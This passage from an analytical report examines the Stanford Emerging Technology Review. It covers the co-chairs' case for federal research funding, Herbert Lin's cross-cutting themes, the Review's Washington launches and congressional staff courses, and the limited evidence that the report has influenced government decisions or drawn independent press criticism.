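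The co-chairs answer the suggestion that private money could replace public money. They argue that investors rightly expect a return and so prefer shorter-term work with a commercial use, while federal funding can support research that has no foreseeable profit but addresses national problems or adds to basic understanding. This is a sound reason for some public funding, and economists have long made the same point about knowledge that anyone can use. It does not establish how much funding is enough, or how to divide it between universities and national laboratories, which the co-chairs say also do basic research. The decline in federal funding as a share of GDP does not establish the right amount either, because nothing shows that the 1964 share was right.

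### Themes that cut across the fields

Lin's fifteen themes are about how technologies develop, and he arranges them in four groups: government and geopolitics, patterns of progress, people and knowledge, and infrastructure. The analysis of manufacturing and technical standards is new in 2026, according to the Hoover Institution.

Frontier bias, the undue focus on the newest technologies, is the most distinctive theme. Lin has seen it among the Review's own readers, who have mostly requested briefings on the latest advances. His counterexamples are ordinary technologies. Russia controls some weapons with chips designed for home and commercial use, and about 75 million AK-47 rifles are in operation because the gun is cheap, simple and durable. Frontier bias also leads people to confuse an invention with its widespread use. After commercial nuclear power began in 1956, optimists expected electricity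 too cheap to meter, but technical, economic and political obstacles limited the spread of nuclear power.

In the foreword, the co-chairs use DeepSeek as their example because its language model showed that success does not always require the most advanced computing resources. The example only partly fits the theme. DeepSeek had less computing power than its American rivals, but it was building a new model in a fast-moving field, while Lin is mainly concerned with new uses of old technologies.

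Another theme is the "valley of death", the period between engineers showing that an invention works and its being able to survive in the market. Research funding usually stops once a technology has proved feasible. The first products are expensive, so few people buy them, and the company cannot reach the volume that would lower its costs. Public or private bridge funding could help, but Lin concedes that funders find it hard to distinguish promising inventions from ones that will never be commercially viable. One newer approach he describes is the focused research organisation, a nonprofit team that builds and tests prototypes for the public good. In March 2023 donors gave $50 million to start two of them.

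In the theme on the spread of technology, Lin argues that American inventions rarely stay under American control for long, and that export controls can extend a lead but not make it permanent. He thinks the extra time is useful only if the government uses it, for instance to reform immigration and attract talented people. He writes that buying time too often becomes an end in itself. He allows for exceptions where scale is critical, and cites large language models because a few companies dominate their development.

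### What the co-chairs advocate in their own names

The co-chairs give their opinions more freely outside the report. At the launch, Rice said that the United States needs to lead in these technologies, partly because a free press and elected representatives hold a democracy's leaders to account. According to the Hoover Institution, Zegart said one of the year's main trends was a growing recognition that basic research and universities need more investment.

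*How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026) summarises an October 2026 episode of Stanford's *World Class* podcast in which Zegart and the host, Colin Kahl, discussed why frontier AI models need independent testing. The Review's 2026 AI chapter does not call for such testing.

This work is not entirely separate from the Review. In the foreword, the co-chairs cite two of Zegart's own publications to support their points about talent: the DeepSeek study and a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Crumbling Foundations of American Strength".

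## How has Washington received the Review?

Five senators, three Democrats and two Republicans, have spoken at the Review's launches in Washington, and its contributors say they have briefed Congress, the White House and several departments. There is much less evidence that anyone in government has used the report in their work, and no evidence has emerged that it changed a decision. Most accounts of the launches and briefings come from Hoover, which has published full transcripts of the first two launches.

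### The launches

The first Washington event took place on 25 January 2024 at Hoover's office there, ten weeks after the launch on campus. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, called the report "an invaluable resource", according to the Hoover Institution. Senator Mark Warner, the Democrat whose question had started the project, was grateful for Stanford's list of ten technologies but unsure whether such lists were useful. Some years earlier he had asked the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the White House science office and the Commerce Department for their priority technologies, and each gave him a different list. "Is the list focusing or is it limiting?" he asked. He feared that a slow-moving government would commit itself to a list that the next breakthrough would make obsolete.

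Zegart answered that the report also covers the links between technologies. In the 2026 foreword, the co-chairs add that the list may change from year to year and that limiting it to ten imposes discipline. Revising the list helps keep the Review up to date, but Warner was asking whether the government should have such a list at all.

He also disagreed with Zegart's suggestion that nobody can bring a technology back once it is "in the wild". He pointed out that cars were on the road for decades before there were safety rules. He doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive law on AI after failing to regulate social media, but he thought it would be crazy to assume that any guardrail would slow innovation and let China win. Rice was more worried about regulating too soon. She had told reporters the month before that regulation had a role, but she warned against accepting limits that adversaries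 would not, Axios reported.

The report's rules bar recommendations, but its contributors made some on stage. Endy asked for money for a laboratory at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop measurement standards for biotechnology. He said an engineered yeast that makes a medicine in California should also make it in Indiana without a new research project. Li asked Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act and suggested that existing regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration, update their rules for AI in their own fields. She opposed calls to stop AI development and asked whether anyone who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause had paused. She considered existential risk a topic for academic discussion and saw disinformation, job losses and bias as more urgent. Her chapter later dropped its section on existential risk.

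Young returned for the second launch, which he hosted with John Hickenlooper, a Democrat from Colorado, in the Dirksen Senate Office Building on 25 February 2025. He said he had "consistently read" the Review "since its first publication" (Hoover Institution transcript, 2025). This is the clearest statement by a legislator that he reads the Review, though he made it at the Review's own event. He also said that the country should not be cutting research.

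Hickenlooper called for a national data privacy law, independent evaluations of AI and closer work with allies. An article from the Hoover Institution (2025) reports that he welcomed the Review as a way of raising awareness, and quotes him as saying that the country does not yet feel enough urgency. In the transcript, that remark ends a passage about getting schoolchildren interested in science. He thanked Rice, Hoover and Stanford but did not mention the Review.

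Zegart opened the panel by saying that her team's only request was to hear how it could help. She closed it by advising Congress to provide computing power to keep the United States at the forefront of science. She compared computing power to the interstate highways of the 1950s and the Strategic Petroleum Reserve of the 1970s, which both served security and the economy. The next day she and three other contributors discussed the report at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. The Council also worked with them on a short podcast series, *The Interconnect*.

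The third launch was in the US Capitol on 28 January 2026. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, spoke of rapid progress across many fields and of the large sums the government was spending to study the security challenges of AI and quantum computing, according to the Hoover Institution. Senator Dave McCormick, a Republican from Pennsylvania, said that continued American leadership was "within our grasp" but depended on the right choices about regulation, talent, immigration and funding for basic research. The last three also concern the co-chairs. Hoover's article does not include either senator's opinion of the report.

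Zegart named three trends of the past year: growing US-China rivalry in every field, greater awareness that the government must avoid strategic surprises such as DeepSeek's model, and more support for funding basic research. Li urged teachers, journalists, policymakers and others not to be too negative about AI. Koonin argued that nuclear power must play a big role if countries want to cut emissions, and that the climate threat was "nowhere near existential".

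Widom said that when she began discussing the project with officials in Washington two years earlier, about a third of the questions were about AI. "Now it seems to be 95% AI," she said. These figures are her impressions from those conversations, not counts. The few audience questions in Hoover's transcripts show no such shift by early 2025. One of the five questions at the 2024 launch was mainly about AI. The two in 2025 were about why electric cars could not recharge themselves as they drove and about quantum computers. Widom encouraged her listeners to read about biotechnology too, because it raises hard questions about what research scientists should and should not do.

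### Briefings and courses for congressional staff

According to the Hoover Institution, contributors discussed the report around its 2025 launch with members of Congress, the National Security Council, the White House science office, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and the State Department, and held briefings at the Defense Department and with the intelligence community. In the 2026 foreword, the co-chairs give a similar list for the past year, add the Commerce Department, and mention roundtables for chief executives, journalists, state and local leaders and European officials. These are the Review's own claims, and neither list includes officials' names or attendance figures.

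The Review offers a one-day course at Stanford for permanent congressional staff in middle or senior positions. The Hoover Institution's *About the Program* lists lectures, laboratory visits and a keynote from the co-chairs. It says that Hoover will pay for flights, ground transport and meals, and that it complies with congressional ethics rules. The syllabus covers the report's findings, American leadership in innovation, the role of universities and the risks to both. The co-chairs base their case for federal research funding on those last three subjects. On 30 May 2024, sixteen technology specialists from Senate and House offices attended a similar day, according to the Hoover Institution's *2024 in the Media* (2024).

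The co-chairs also write that they have "organized and participated in" dozens of programmes, including multiday boot camps for congressional staff on AI, biotechnology and emerging technologies in general. These may include events that others ran, since other parts of Stanford run the AI and biotechnology boot camps.

Hoover's Bio-Strategies and Leadership programme, to which Endy belongs, held its second biotechnology course on 19 and 20 February 2026. Hoover reported that twenty staff members from both parties and both chambers attended. They came from more than a dozen members' offices and from bodies including the Senate Intelligence Committee and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The sessions covered biosecurity, DNA synthesis, synthetic cells, the workforce and competition with China. Hoover quotes praise from two unnamed participants.

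The group also toured Antheia, a company that brews ingredients for medicines. Its chief executive, Christina Smolke, is married to Endy. He disclosed this when he testified to Congress, but Hoover's article about the course does not mention it.

HAI runs the AI course, most recently from 10 to 12 August 2026. Li convened it with HAI's director, James Landay, and its executive director, Russell Wald, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). LegiStorm, an independent company that tracks congressional staff and their travel disclosures, counted thirteen Democratic and eleven Republican staffers at HAI's first AI boot camp in 2022. The camps have covered AI's effects on democracy, international security and American intelligence. Staff of the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, have taken part.

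Such courses are older than the Review. In an earlier booklet, Stanford HAI credits Zegart, Lin and Wald with founding the first Stanford boot camp for Congress in 2014. Their popularity is therefore better evidence of demand for Stanford's teaching than for the report.

### Has anyone in government used it?

Attending a launch or a course shows interest in the Review. A citation in a hearing or an official document would show that someone found it useful, and influence would mean that it changed a decision. Searches found no Congressional Research Service reports or hearing testimony that cite the Review, but they did not cover the Congressional Record, the text of bills or agency documents, which may cite it.

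Contributors to the Review testify before Congress, but not necessarily about the Review. In June 2025 Endy addressed two subcommittees of the House science committee. In his written statement (Endy, 2025, in *Funding Biotechnology's Foundations to Fuel Private Sector Innovations*), he asks Congress to have NIST create a Bio-Measurement Laboratory, much as he had proposed at the launch seventeen months before. He also asks for new centres at the Department of Energy to improve biotechnology tools and build AI models for biology. He does not mention the Review, although he leads its work on biotechnology, and says the views are his alone.

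Endy appeared before a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 and proposed moving about 10 percent of the money for applied biotechnology into basic science and better tools (Endy, 2026, *Measures for Victory*). To compare the United States with China, he cited sources including his own earlier testimony, research from another Stanford centre and a statement by Senator Young. Endy is one of the Review's main contributors, but he made these detailed proposals to Congress in his own name. Hoover's list of its fellows' congressional testimony and briefings for 2023–24 has five entries, on subjects from high-speed rail to charter schools, and none is by a co-chair or a member of the faculty council.

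Agreement between the senators and the co-chairs is weak evidence that the Review influenced the senators, because some of that agreement predates the Review. Zegart introduced Young at the 2024 launch as a co-sponsor of the CREATE AI Act and said the report discussed the act, so the bill already existed when the first edition came out. Young had also worked on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

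The Review could also have influenced people through conversation, which leaves no citation. In February 2025 Young was chairing the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. Endy endorsed several of the commission's recommendations in his House testimony, and one of the commission's policy advisers spoke at Hoover's biotechnology course the following year. These people plainly know one another's work, but the public record doesn't show whether any of them learned something from the Review.

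There is better evidence that the problem the Review addresses is real. At the 2024 launch, Widom asked how many people in the room fully understood what a large language model is based on, and counted one person, apparently Li. Tim Persons, a former chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor of federal programmes, told the panel that flying from Washington to the Bay Area had been like switching from Martian to Venusian.

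### Press coverage and criticism

Two news reports from December 2023 cover the first edition in some detail. Axios attended a day of talks and laboratory visits that Stanford held for a handful of journalists, and noted that Hoover "has a clear view" that the United States and its allies should lead in these technologies. The Review openly supports this goal. In the 2026 foreword, the first of the co-chairs' three guiding observations is that American leadership in innovation matters, and they argue that democracies give researchers the freedom to criticise, admit failure and share results.

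The Hoover Institution summarised the Axios story in its newsletter. It quoted passages about the laboratory visits and the connections between fields, but left out the remark about Hoover's clear view and the description of Hoover as a conservative think tank.

The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution and School of Engineering launch emerging technology review* (2023) placed the Review among the many think tanks, conferences and policy groups that already try to shape technology policy. Widom replied in the article that the Review was "fairly unique" in drawing on academic knowledge. Patrick Biggs, an army engineer and Hoover fellow, thought it could also start discussions about ethics that companies and governments have little incentive to hold.

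The two articles quote only people who had a post at Stanford or were advising the project, so they show how insiders described the Review to reporters, not what independent specialists thought of it. The articles' lack of outside criticism is not evidence of approval. Reviews in policy journals would be better evidence, but the searches did not cover them.

The sharpest disagreement in either article came from John Taylor, one of the Review's co-chairs. The Daily described the report's concern that universities were losing talent and influence to industry, and asked Taylor about a growing disconnect between universities, business and government. Taylor had signed the foreword that raised the concern, but he did not immediately see a disconnect. He had left Stanford four times for public policy jobs and returned each time, and he said there was "more connectivity than people realize". Both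 views can be true if people like Taylor still move easily between Stanford and Washington while most new AI PhDs go to industry.
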